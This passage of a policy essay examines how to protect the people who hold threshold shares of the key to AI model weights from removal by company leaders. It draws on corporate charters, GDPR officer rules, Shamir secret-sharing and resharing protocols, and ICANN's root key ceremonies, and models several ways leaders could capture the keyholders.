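The trust was weakened further in 2026 when one of its directors resigned in May and it had still not filled the seat in October. According to loops, that left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive normally able to break a tie. A fixed threshold would prevent this problem for keyholders.

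Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' voting power will end if fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. Once the founders' voting power ends, the board will become staggered, with three-year terms, according to KSL. Delaware's for-cause rule would then apply unless Anthropic's charter provides otherwise, so directors would gain protection from dismissal without cause only after most of the founders had left.

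### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI's protections came from regulators. Because it began as a nonprofit, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its 2025 restructuring, and they obtained a list of commitments in return. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company and can remove them. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can also remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. Fried and Reiter think investors therefore have little reason to remove directors. Their view supports letting an outside body choose a dismissed keyholder's successor.

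The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of how OpenAI has kept its commitments, committee chair Zico Kolter testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback. This is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a refusal.

The committee members' own seats look less secure. Under the nonprofit's 2017 certificate, its directors elect and remove one another, so committee members who upset most of their colleagues could lose their seats. Every Foundation director except Kolter also sits on the company's board. The agreements required OpenAI to name a second Foundation-only director within a year. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not done so after ten months, and asked it to confirm that the committee's rights would survive an IPO.

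Enforcement rests almost entirely with the two attorneys general. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, means or political strength for it, and see little that anyone else could do. A company that makes a similar agreement about keyholders should let the keyholders enforce it as well.

### Europe's data protection officers

A statute can protect someone whom a company appoints and pays. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to have a data protection officer, who monitors whether they handle personal data lawfully. The company chooses the officer, who is often an employee. Article 38 forbids the company to tell the officer how to do the job, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, blocking a promotion counts as a penalty, and so does threatening a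 penalty. If the company breaks these rules, the officer can go to court, and the national authority can fine the company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban depends on the company's motive, so an employer can try to avoid it by giving a different reason. In 2018 the German engineering company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer after a few months, saying it was reorganising and would give the work to an outside firm. German law goes further than the EU ban. Where an officer is compulsory, it allows dismissal only for a reason serious enough to end the job without notice, and this protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the role. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether national law could be this strict. In June 2022 the Court ruled that it could, as long as the law didn't prevent the dismissal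 of an officer who was unqualified or failed to do the job.

The second main case concerned conflicts of interest. The chipmaker X-FAB removed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. In February 2023 the Court of Justice repeated its view of the German rule and added that an officer has a conflict if another role involves deciding why or how the company processes personal data. The German labour court then sided with X-FAB.

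The Leistritz officer needed the stricter German rule because the ban on retaliation alone did not prevent removal through a reorganisation, and lab leaders could eliminate a keyholder's post just as easily. The X-FAB case shows that a conflict-of-interest rule can end an appointment, so a keyholder charter should require a check for conflicts before the appointment and bar the company from creating one by giving the keyholder other duties.

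Congress could pass a similar ban. It would restrict how a company treats its own keyholders, so it should be easier to defend than a limit on the president's power to dismiss officials. US law already bars listed companies from firing employees for reporting securities fraud, and courts can order reinstatement.

The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides no such protection yet. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether they will restrict the dismissal of safety staff or auditors. A team that the chief executive can disband, or an auditor the company can replace after a bad report, would have less protection than a German data protection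 officer.

### An amendment clause and a right to sue

Changing the rules should take at least as many keyholders as unlocking the weights. Suppose a company has a 4-of-7 scheme and its leaders have three allies among the keyholders. If three keyholders could amend the rules, they could lower the threshold to three and unlock the weights the same day. An outside body should also have to agree to any change, since its interest in the rules doesn't depend on who holds the seats.

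An AI company's leaders could remove a charter clause they disliked by merging the company into a shell whose charter omits it. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court let preferred shareholders of Avatex vote on such a merger because the company's charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In earlier cases, shareholders had no vote because their companies' charters lacked those words.

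The following wording is for a 4-of-7 scheme. It would go in the corporate charter as a right attached to a special share that the outside body holds, and each keyholder's contract would repeat it.

1. No change to the rules on keyholders, including this clause, takes effect unless the outside body and at least four keyholders consent in writing.
2. No change may shorten the term of a serving keyholder, reduce the keyholder's pay or add a condition for keeping the seat. Codes of conduct and rules on eligibility count as conditions.
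3. Clauses 1 and 2 apply to changes made by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise. The company may transfer the weights only with the approval of four keyholders and only to a recipient who has accepted these rules.
4. Any keyholder, including one whom the company claims to have removed, may sue in his or her own name to enforce these rules. So may any body that appoints a keyholder. The company pays the costs from a fund that it sets up in advance and does not control.
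5. The company accepts that a breach would cause irreparable harm and that a court may order it to keep a keyholder in office.

Clause 5 can't bind a judge, but Delaware courts often give weight to such an admission. The admission addresses the point on which the dismissed inspectors general lost their bid for reinstatement. The fund in clause 4 matters because a company that stops paying its keyholders is unlikely to pay their lawyers.

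Under clause 2, if a drafting mistake gives keyholders too much, the company is bound by it until their terms end, which could take seven years or more. The company could correct the mistake for new appointees at once, with the consents that clause 1 requires. Clause 1 also gives the outside body a veto that it could misuse or fail to use, so the charter should name a second body to take over if the first closes down or doesn't reply within, say, 90 days.

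## Controlling who can reissue the keys

A keyholder can lawfully hold office and still be powerless if the company's engineers have given seven other people key shares that unlock the weights. The inspectors general whom President Trump dismissed in January 2025 were just as powerless once their agencies cut off their access.

How easily engineers could reissue the shares depends on the design. In some schemes one person can issue new shares alone. Others require at least k of the existing keyholders to take part, so anyone with the legal right to replace a keyholder also needs the cooperation of that keyholder's colleagues.

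### Splitting a key among three people

The method in Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, is easiest to follow in a 2-of-3 scheme. Suppose that the key is 20 and that the keyholders are Ana, Ben and Cara. The dealer, meaning whoever splits the key, picks a random number, say 3, and forms the line

f(x) = 20 + 3x.

Ana receives f(1) = 23, Ben receives f(2) = 26 and Cara receives f(3) = 29. Any two of them can find where the line starts. Ana and Ben, for example, double Ana's share and subtract Ben's to get 2 × 23 − 26 = 20. Ana can't do this alone, because a line through her point could start at any number.

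The dealer knows the key and could secretly use it to give new people a working set of shares. *Secret sharing scheme based on hashing* (2023) describes a system in which the dealer keeps this power permanently. The dealer can replace everyone's shares, change the threshold or revoke a participant's share. Revoking a share lowers the threshold by one, unless the dealer compensates with one of the spare "controlling" shares kept for this purpose. If the dealer worked for an AI company, its leaders could quickly have every keyholder replaced.

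A keyholder scheme should have no dealer. The keyholders' devices can generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it. If the company insists on a dealer, outside witnesses should watch the dealer's machine being wiped after the split.

Shamir also noted that some people can hold more shares than others. In his example, signing a company's cheques takes three shares, and the president holds three and can sign alone. A charter should say that each keyholder has exactly one share. Otherwise, a chief executive who held four shares could meet the threshold of a "4-of-7" scheme alone.

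### Moving the key to a changed group

Keyholders can change their shares without changing the key. *Proactive secret sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, proposed doing this periodically to stop a thief who steals one share at a time. Each keyholder contributes a random line that starts at zero, and everyone adds the results to their shares. If the contributions add up to 5x, the line becomes 20 + 8x and the shares become 28, 36 and 44. A thief who took Ana's old 23 and later Ben's new 36 would calculate 2 × 23 − 36 = 10, but the key is still 20. Lab leaders who persuaded one keyholder a year to hand over a copy of a share would have the same problem.

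Resharing goes further and moves the key to different people. *Pivot* (2026), a cryptography paper on keys that several servers hold jointly, describes a way to do this without ever assembling the key. Suppose that Dev is to replace Cara. Ana and Ben know that twice Ana's share minus Ben's share gives the key, so Ana doubles her share to get 46 and Ben negates his to get −26. Each hides that number as the value at x = 0 of a new random line. Ana chooses 46 + 4x, Ben chooses −26 + 3x, and each sends every member of the new group a different point from their line.

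| New keyholder | From Ana's line | From Ben's line | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (x = 1) | 50 | −23 | 27 |
| Ben (x = 2) | 54 | −20 | 34 |
| Dev (x = 3) | 58 | −17 | 41 |

The new shares lie on the line 20 + 7x, so any two of them still give 20, though nobody has seen that number. Cara took no part, and her old share, 29, combined with Ana's new one gives 26 instead of 20.

A dishonest member could ruin the process. If Ben started from −20 instead of −26, the new shares would fit together but produce 26, and the weights would stay locked. *Pivot* therefore requires each old member to prove that the starting number comes from a valid share. The new group then signs a certificate. Keyholders should not destroy their old shares until those checks are complete, and a trial decryption of a harmless file would be a sensible extra precaution.

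*CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) addresses a danger during the handover. The system is designed for blockchains, where the computers that hold a secret come and go. In a 4-of-7 scheme, leaders might have three allies in the outgoing group and three in the incoming one. Neither group of allies has enough shares alone, but for a short time the leaders have access to six. CHURP temporarily raises the number needed to seven, refreshes the shares, and then lowers the number to four again.

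CHURP's guarantees have conditions that a drafter should ask engineers about. In a 4-of-7 scheme, four correct contributions are enough for a handover, but if three members may be sabotaging it, CHURP guarantees completion only when all seven take part. A 5-of-7 scheme falls outside the guarantees because an attacker could hold four shares without learning the key, and CHURP assumes that this number is less than half the group. The published CHURP code is a research prototype that its developers say is not for deployment. Yurek, Xiang and colleagues later designed a protocol to cope better with faulty participants, described in *Long Live The Honey Badger*. If the seven keyholders can meet in person, a simpler procedure with witnesses may be good enough.

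### Why removal needs the other keyholders

A group of fewer than k keyholders can't reshare the key, whatever software they use, because their combined shares give them no information about it. If three members of a 4-of-7 scheme could move the key to a group of their choice, they could move it to themselves and unlock the weights, which the scheme makes impossible.

Requiring k keyholders to replace anyone protects those whose refusal blocks a request, because at most k − 1 keyholders support a blocked request. If k is four and four of seven keyholders refuse, the other three can't reshare the keys without help from at least one refuser, even if the company has validly dismissed all four. If only three refuse, the other four can replace them, but those four could already have granted the request.

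A keyholder may refuse a request and still agree to a resharing, which is the weak point. Leaders could present the resharing as routine maintenance after a lawful dismissal, and a conscientious keyholder might feel obliged to cooperate. *Pivot* and CHURP also both allow a resharing to change the threshold, so a keyholder could approve a new list of names without noticing that k had dropped from four to three. Each device should display the names and the threshold before its owner agrees.

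Resharing also leaves the old shares usable together. Cara's 29 is useless with the new shares, but if Ana has kept her old 23, they can still recover 20. Shamir wrote that deleting a share means making it inaccessible even to the person leaving. Over ten years, a 4-of-7 scheme might have several former keyholders, and leaders who collected four shares from the same old set could open any copy of the weights encrypted with that key. Keyholders should destroy their old shares in front of witnesses. They should also periodically approve re-encrypting the weights with a new key and destroying every copy encrypted with the old one.

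### Copies, running models and new models

These protections fail if the company's leaders have an unencrypted backup, an earlier version of the model saved during training or a complete recovery key in the company's safe, any of which would let them ignore all seven keyholders. A recovery key is the most likely of these to appear in a charter, since companies reasonably fear losing a model for good. Whoever controls that key can unlock the weights and issue shares to new keyholders, so it needs at least as much protection as the ordinary shares.

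A model must also be unlocked wherever it runs. In Shamir's cheque-signing example, a machine briefly rebuilds the key, signs and destroys its copy. A commercial model runs all day on many machines at once, and the hardware of each one has to prevent copying. Shamir's scheme therefore works better for a model in storage than for one serving customers.

New models are harder to protect because the company creates them on its own machines. Leaders who couldn't decrypt this year's model might leave next year's outside the scheme. A charter should cover every model above a stated level of capability, including altered versions of old ones, and require encryption from the first saved version. The company wouldn't need approvals to do this, because public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a file for the keyholders, and only decrypting it takes k of them. But cryptography can't force a company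 to encrypt a file, so someone outside the company must be able to inspect the training machines and the backups.

### The volunteers behind the internet's root key

A scheme of this general kind has run since 2010 in the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has tampered with the system's answers, and the root key is at the top of the chain of signatures. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names and addresses, is responsible for the root key, and an ICANN affiliate does the work under the name IANA.

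Twenty-one volunteers hold credentials. Fourteen are "crypto officers", seven for each of two secure sites in Virginia and California. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows any three of a site's seven to activate the device that contains the root key. The other seven hold shares of a recovery key that decrypts the backups, and rebuilding that key takes five shares. No person or organisation may ever have the whole recovery key, and each of the seven must prove once a year that they still have their share. That yearly check would suit weight keyholders too, since a lost share might otherwise go unnoticed until someone needed it.

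IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* sets out how volunteers become representatives. Anyone may submit a statement of interest except people from ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. When a place opens, IANA chooses candidates for integrity, technical understanding and a geographical mix, and has them vetted. The work is unpaid, though travel support is available.

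IANA can also dismiss a crypto officer who fails to attend at least one ceremony a year. It can retire one after more than five years, though it replaces at most one for length of service at each regular ceremony. Officers who resign are expected to carry on until a successor takes over. The dates in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* show that four of the original 21 representatives were still serving in November 2026, and that the other 17 had served almost eleven years on average. ICANN's *Root KSK TCR Review* (2014) reports that by January 2014 one representative had resigned and ICANN had removed none on other grounds.

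The long service of IANA's officers is weak evidence that the appointment rules are safe. Their main task is to confirm that staff follow a published script, so they have little reason to refuse and IANA has little reason to replace them. An AI company's leaders would have much more to gain from choosing the keyholders.

The better lesson is IANA's openness. It broadcasts its ceremonies, usually held four times a year, and publishes the audit footage. Outside witnesses attend, and staff seal the equipment in numbered, tamper-evident bags. *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) describes one such ceremony, in April 2024, at which IANA replaced two recovery holders and reissued all the recovery credentials. The rules in force in October 2022 required all seven recovery holders to attend when IANA issued new shares. Procedures like these would make it difficult to replace a group of keyholders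 secretly.

### How ICANN's staff can get past the volunteers

The crypto officers have less physical control than their title suggests. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), each officer holds a metal key to a safe deposit box, but IANA keeps the box and the smartcard inside it in its own building. The smartcards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the public policy. Foley (2024), in *KSK Ceremony 52 Debrief Notes*, says that IANA relies on physical security to protect the cards and would do without a PIN if it could.

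IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill the officers' boxes, on film, if the officers are unavailable and signatures are about to expire. If the recovery holders are unavailable, staff can generate a new root key and publish it. Staff had already drilled the boxes of two volunteers who resigned, according to slides from IANA (2020).

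In spring 2020, the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling, so IANA considered either drilling open their boxes or having them send in their keys. On a mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without the volunteers present would "shatter confidence" in the model. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reported that four volunteers sent their keys and staff stood in for them at the April ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that the session produced signatures for nine months instead of the usual three, so nobody had to meet again until February 2021.

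An AI company could justify similar exceptions, which would defeat the scheme. Leaders could declare a keyholder "unavailable" for refusing, or send the keyholder home and then drill open their box. Approving ordinary use in advance is safer. Weight keyholders should keep their shares away from the company's premises, as ICANN's recovery holders do, and the charter should give staff no way to use a share without its owner.

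ICANN can tolerate the exceptions because a false root key would be easy to notice. Computers around the world have to accept a new key before it is much use. IANA generated the latest key in April 2024, and ICANN began signing with it on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. The old key stays valid until January 2027. By contrast, nobody has to accept a copy of a model's weights for it to work, and the copying may leave no public trace.

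ICANN handles new keys well. Staff generate each key at a ceremony and may not use it until the protected backups have reached both sites. They must destroy retired keys and may not archive them. An equivalent rule would bar an AI company from using a new model until the keyholders' devices had confirmed that they controlled it.

### Who should authorise a resharing

The table compares five answers.

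| Who authorises | What leaders need to install their own keyholders | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders | Nothing | Every other protection becomes irrelevant |
| An outside body | Control of that body | The body can unlock the weights by itself |
| Lab leaders and an outside body | Control of that body | The keyholders have no say |
| k keyholders | k allies | Colleagues protect each other or pick friends |
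| k keyholders and an outside body | k allies and control of that body | Either side can stall a proper replacement |

Few companies would write the first answer into a charter. It is more likely to apply by default, when the charter doesn't specify who can reissue the keys and the security team administers the system.

An outside body that could reissue shares without the keyholders would need the key or some way to get it, so it would in effect be a single keyholder. Leaders, or a government that wanted the model, would then need to capture one organisation instead of four people. Requiring the leaders' signature as well wouldn't help, since they are the people asking for the reissue.

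Leaving the choice to k keyholders keeps the key inside the group, but it also lets keyholders protect a corrupt colleague. In a 4-of-7 scheme, a keyholder who sells approvals cannot be replaced if three of the other six refuse to take part, because only three are left to reshare. The three who refuse and the corrupt keyholder also hold enough shares between them to unlock the weights. In a 5-of-7 scheme, two refusals are enough to block replacement.

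Requiring both k keyholders and an outside body to approve any reissue seems best. The statement that the outside body signs to end a notice period could also name the new keyholder and the threshold, and the devices would not reshare the key without it. The outside body's signature couldn't stop k corrupt keyholders from unlocking the weights, but it would make it harder for them to give their seats to friends, or for leaders to pass off an improper dismissal as routine.

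A joint rule makes deadlock more likely, which could be partly addressed by separating the power to cancel a share from the power to issue one. The panel that judges removals could cancel a share on its own by instructing the machines that run the model to reject it. As with a suspension, a panel that misused this power could lock the model but not open it. However, the safeguard works only on machines that enforce the cancellation, so a keyholder with three allies and an encrypted copy of the weights could still unlock them elsewhere.

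Installing a successor is harder, because even a routine replacement at the end of a term needs k keyholders to cooperate. Until they do, the outgoing keyholder's share still works, whatever the charter says about holdover. ICANN's recovery holders can hand the sealed card to a successor without help from colleagues, but this depends on the predecessor being willing and not having copied the share. A tamper-resistant device would make copying harder, so a handover could cover ordinary retirements, followed by a full resharing.

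For contested cases, each keyholder's contract should require them to take part in any resharing that the outside body has properly certified. It should also let the appointing bodies sue keyholders who don't, so that a court could order them individually to cooperate. The charter would have to distinguish requests to reshare from requests to use the weights, which keyholders must always be free to refuse.

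Four determined keyholders in a 4-of-7 scheme could defy even a court order, and the other three could not replace them. The only certain way to break that deadlock is to give someone else another route to the key. If a company won't accept the risk of deadlock, the least bad option is a recovery key that requires five of seven shares, with the shares stored outside the company and held by people whom outside bodies appoint. The company's leaders should fill none of those seats, because they will use whichever route to the key is easier.

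## Testing four sets of rules on a seven-keyholder scheme

To compare the protections, suppose that the same lab leaders try to get round each of them in the same scheme. The scheme has seven keyholders, and unlocking the weights takes four approvals. Each keyholder serves seven years, and one term ends each year. The leaders want to copy the weights to another company they own. One keyholder is already compliant and the other six refuse, so the leaders need three more compliant keyholders.

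| Rules | Early dismissal | Who fills an empty seat | Who issues the new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. At will | At any time, without a reason | The leaders | The company's security team |
| B. Notice | After 30 days' notice and written reasons | The leaders, who may use acting replacements | The company's security team |
| C. For cause | For neglect or misconduct, as judged by the company's board | The leaders | The company's security team |
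| D. Capped | On the grounds in the sample clause for keyholders, as judged by an outside panel | The leaders for three seats, outside bodies for four | Four existing keyholders |

The calculations rest on these assumptions:

- The six refusers never change their minds, and everyone the leaders appoint approves.
- The compliant keyholder joined most recently, so that term ends last. Under the capped rules, this keyholder has one of the leaders' three seats.
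- The leaders fill a vacancy on the day it opens, and issuing a share takes no time.
- The threshold stays at four approvals, however many seats are empty.
- The leaders obey the rules.

The last assumption makes the first three sets of rules look stronger than they are. If the leaders were willing to break those rules, the security team could give them four working shares the same day. Under the capped rules, the leaders would still need help with the resharing from three of the refusers.

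### How long the leaders have to wait

Under the at-will rules, the leaders dismiss three refusers in the morning and have four approvals by the afternoon.

Under the notice rules, replacing the three refusers should take 30 days, since the leaders can send all three notices at once. But if the leaders can put the refusers on leave and appoint acting replacements during the notice period, they can get their approvals on the first day. President Trump replaced the intelligence agencies' inspector general this way in 2020. The leaders still have to give written reasons, but they can finish copying the weights before anyone reads those reasons.

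Under the for-cause rules, leaders who have no grounds for dismissal must wait for three terms to end. That takes two to three years, depending on how soon the next term ends. It takes a year longer if the compliant keyholder's term is among the first three to end, because the leaders gain nothing by refilling that seat.

Some refusers will leave before their terms end, which shortens the wait. Four people have left the seven recovery seats for the internet's root key since 2010, or about 3.5% a year, according to IANA's list of key custodians. On the European Central Bank's executive board, nine of the fourteen former members in the earlier comparison completed eight years, which implies that about 5% left each year. Keyholders who have just defied the company that pays them may be more likely to leave, so 10% a year seems sensible for planning. At that rate, fewer than half would complete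 a seven-year term.

Suppose that a term ended just before the refusal, and that each refuser has a 10% chance of leaving early in any year. After one year, one refuser's term has ended, so the leaders need at least two of the other five to have left early. The chance of that is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 8%.

After two years, two terms have ended and the leaders need only one early departure among the other four. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.81⁴, or about 57%. The table gives the average wait for several rates of early departure, assuming the keyholders leave independently.

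| Yearly chance of leaving early | Average wait if a term ends the next day | Average wait if a term ended the day before |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 3.5% | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 10% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |

A drafter who promises a company's critics "three years of protection" should therefore expect to deliver about two.

The capped rules have no equivalent figure, because the leaders can appoint only three of the seven keyholders. One of those three is already an ally, and the leaders can replace the other two, who refuse, when their terms end, which takes between one and six years. The leaders then have three approvals and can't appoint a fourth ally.

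The leaders could still wait for an outside body to appoint, by accident, someone who would approve the request. The four outside seats produce four appointments every seven years. If, for illustration, one new appointee in ten would approve, the leaders would wait for ten appointments on average, or about seventeen and a half years. More early departures would also shorten this wait, and an outside body that sympathised with the leaders could end it at the next vacancy.

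### Four attacks

Leaders who don't want to wait can accuse refusers of misconduct. They don't need to do this under the at-will or notice rules, but under the for-cause rules a finding by the company's board opens a seat at once. Suppose again that a determined investigator could find a plausible ground against one person in five. At the start, the leaders need grounds against three of the six refusers and have a 10% chance of finding them. After one term has ended, they need grounds against two of five, and the chance rises to 26%. After two have ended, they need grounds against one of four, and the chance is 59%. Accusations are therefore most useful for skipping the last year of the wait.

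A dismissed keyholder can sue, but the for-cause rules in this example don't keep the keyholder in office during the lawsuit. The keyholder would have to win a court order to stay in office, like Lisa Cook's but for a private office, before a successor approved the copying.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an accusation is a pretext. Anuradha Mittal, the ousted chair of Ben & Jerry's, sued Unilever in March 2026, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum said she had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Both accounts may be partly true. Under the capped rules, the outside panel would judge such a dispute. Even if it wrongly believed an accusation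 against an outside body's keyholder, the leaders would not get the seat.

A retroactive eligibility rule is quicker. The seven keyholders in this example have served from less than one year to almost seven. If the company announced a four-year service limit and counted years already served, three keyholders would have to leave, all of them refusers, and the compliant newcomer would stay. Under the for-cause rules, this would give the leaders four approvals the same day without accusing anyone. It would also avoid the notice rules, because a keyholder who becomes ineligible has not formally been dismissed.

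The capped rules are weaker here than they look. If a four-year limit emptied any of the leaders' own seats, the leaders could refill them, so they might have three allies immediately instead of after several years. Worse, these rules don't stop a company from amending the cap. The leaders would still need three refusers to take part in a resharing, and the refusers would have good reason to decline. But a scheme shouldn't depend on their refusal alone, so the capped rules also need the sample amendment clause for a company's charter.

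Leaving seats empty keeps opponents out of them, but it gains the leaders no approvals under any of the four sets, because the threshold is fixed. Empty seats help the leaders when they also control who fills them later. Ben & Jerry's is an example. Six of its board's eight members had gone by January 2026, and Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that the company selected three new directors in August. Co-founder Ben Cohen argues that the company appointed them improperly, while its spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement.

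Under the capped rules, the leaders could leave their own three seats empty. All four outside keyholders would then have to agree before anyone could run the model or reshare the key. That would hurt the leaders too, but they might accept some disruption to persuade investors that the scheme was unworkable. The power to fill any empty seat, including the leaders' own, should therefore pass to an outside body after a deadline.

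A company could also use money to get a keyholder to resign. HR Grapevine's *Former Ben and Jerry's chair claims smear threat as board row intensifies* (2025) reports Mittal's claim that executives offered her a senior post at a nonprofit funded by Unilever if she resigned, and threatened to publish defamatory statements about her if she didn't. Magnum rejected her allegations. A keyholder might well accept such an offer, especially near the end of a term.

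Under the for-cause rules the attack is cheap. The three refusers whose terms end soonest have on average half a year, a year and a half, and two and a half years left. If each earns $150,000 a year, the leaders could pay all three everything they would have earned for

4.5 × $150,000 = $675,000.

Under the capped rules, the leaders can buy a resignation from an outside seat but can't choose the successor. If one successor in ten would approve, the leaders would need about ten resignations. At an average of three and a half years' pay each, these would cost about $5 million, which a frontier AI company could easily afford. But the outside bodies would notice a series of paid resignations long before the tenth, which would probably stop the leaders. To make sure of this, the charter should ban any payment or job offer for leaving and require every departing keyholder to disclose what the company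 has offered.

The table shows what each method achieves and which clause stops it.

| Method | A. At will | B. Notice | C. For cause | D. Capped | Clause that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the rules | Same day | Same day with acting replacements, otherwise 30 days | 2–3 years, or about 1.5–2.2 with 10% leaving early each year | Never by appointments alone | Cap on the seats leaders fill |
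| Pretextual accusation | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Works if the leaders find enough plausible grounds | Fails unless the panel is misled, and doesn't give leaders an outside seat | Outside panel, with the keyholder in office until it rules |
| Retroactive eligibility rule | Unnecessary | Avoids the notice period | Same day | May bring three allies at once, but not a fourth | No new conditions for serving keyholders, and outside consent to amendments |
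| Seats left empty | No approvals | No approvals until an acting replacement arrives | No approvals until the leaders fill them | No approvals, but can lock the model | Fixed threshold, no acting keyholders, and a deadline after which an outside body fills the seat |
| Payment to resign | Unnecessary | Avoids the notice period | Works for about $675,000 | Buys only another outside choice | Outside choice of successor, and a ban on payments for leaving |

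No single clause stops all the attacks. Outside appointment comes closest, because leaders gain less from opening a seat, however they do it, when they can't choose who fills it. But leaders who can amend the charter can remove that rule.

### Removing a keyholder who should go

Rules that protect honest keyholders from removal also protect unfit ones. The table shows how long each set of rules takes to remove a keyholder who takes a bribe, falls seriously ill or stops answering messages. The times for the capped rules assume that the panel decides three weeks after the keyholder's 21-day reply period ends, and that the company sends an unreachable keyholder three requests in a row, with a week to answer each.

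| Rules | Bribed | Ill | Unreachable | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. At will | Same day | Same day | Same day | Almost nothing |
| B. Notice | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | About $12,300 in pay |
| C. For cause | Days or weeks, but a year or more if a court keeps the keyholder in office | When the term ends, unless the keyholder resigns | A few weeks | Legal fees, and up to seven years' pay for an ill keyholder |
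| D. Capped | About 6 weeks, plus any court challenge | About 6 weeks, plus any court challenge | About 9 weeks, plus any court challenge | Pay, lawyers and the panel's fees |

The at-will rules remove a bribed keyholder much faster than the other sets, but only when the leaders want to remove them. If the leaders paid the bribe, they have no reason to dismiss the keyholder under any of the first three sets. Only the capped rules let someone else bring the charge and an independent panel decide it.

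The for-cause rules handle illness worst, because illness is neither neglect nor misconduct. A keyholder who falls into a coma in the first month of a term could keep the seat for almost seven years. A for-cause clause therefore needs a separate ground for incapacity, as in the sample clause.

The capped rules also have a gap, because a suspension under the sample clause lasts at most 14 days and the panel may need 42 days to rule. A keyholder facing strong evidence of bribery could then approve requests again for four weeks. The panel should be able to extend a suspension until it rules.

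A removed keyholder must also be replaced. If an outside body takes 60 days to choose a successor, replacing a bribed keyholder takes about three and a half months, and replacing an unreachable one takes about four months. The resharing then requires four of the other six keyholders to take part.

A delay of this length does fairly little harm if only one keyholder is affected. A bribed keyholder helps a bad request as much as a compliant appointee does, raising its chance of success from 0.3% to 1.6% in the earlier illustration. If honest keyholders also wrongly refuse one good request in ten, an absent keyholder raises the chance that a good request fails from 0.3% to 1.6%. Two bribed or two absent keyholders would raise the corresponding chance to 8%, so the panel should treat a second case as urgent.

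Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson made a related point in Cook's case. The Congressional Research Service reports that she saw no injury to the government from Cook staying in office, apart from the harm a president supposedly suffers when a governor acts against his wishes. One bad keyholder among seven can do somewhat more damage, but not enough to justify letting the leaders dismiss all seven at will.

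The custodians of the internet's root key show how a scheme can prepare for absences. The procedure that IANA adopted in 2022 requires staff to try every known means of reaching a missing recovery holder, and recommends that each holder name an emergency contact. Staff then try to retrieve the smartcard. If they have any doubt about whether its sealed bag has been tampered with, they should treat the share as compromised. Twelve people in a backup pool are supposed to be ready to fill a vacancy immediately. A keyholder scheme could copy all of this, as long as the outside bodies choose the backups for their own seats. Unlike the recovery holders, its keyholders should have a contractual duty to do the job.

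Replacing a keyholder doesn't restore a lost share. Turner reported for the news site DIGIT that the trustee who lost his part of the key to the cryptologic association's 2025 election resigned, and that the association replaced him with Michel Abdalla. The votes already cast stayed unreadable. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* explains that IANA starts planning to split its recovery key again only if holders lose more than one share. After two losses, that 5-of-7 key has no spare shares. A 4-of-7 scheme could survive three losses, but it should require reissuing the shares after the first loss.

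### Warning signs for an auditor

An auditor should begin with the machines, because any of these faults lets the leaders use the weights without replacing anyone:

- The security team can make a working share without four keyholders. The auditor should ask the team to try, using a harmless file.
- Someone at the company has an unencrypted copy of the weights or a complete recovery key.
- Old shares from former keyholders can still unlock a current copy of the weights.
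- A permission to run, retrain or copy the model has no end date.

The charter and contracts can reveal a scheme that the leaders could take over lawfully:

- The rules restrict "removal" but not suspension, codes of conduct, new eligibility rules or abolition of the post.
- The threshold is a majority of the keyholders in office instead of a fixed number.
- Staff may act for a keyholder whom they consider "unavailable".
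- The leaders choose, pay or can close a body that fills an outside seat or judges removals. Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation announced in July 2026 that it would shut down by the end of the year after Magnum cut its funding, according to Fortune's *They ain't got no soul* (2026). An outside body that depended on an AI company's money could disappear in the same way.
- Only the company can sue to enforce the rules.

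The scheme's records may show that a takeover has already started:

- Two or more of the seven terms now end in the same year.
- A seat has stayed empty past its deadline, or an "acting" keyholder has approved a request.
- A complaint, investigation or new rule appeared within weeks of a refusal. The auditor should check when the company first learned of the facts behind it.
- Keyholders left early and then received jobs, grants or payments from the company or its investors.
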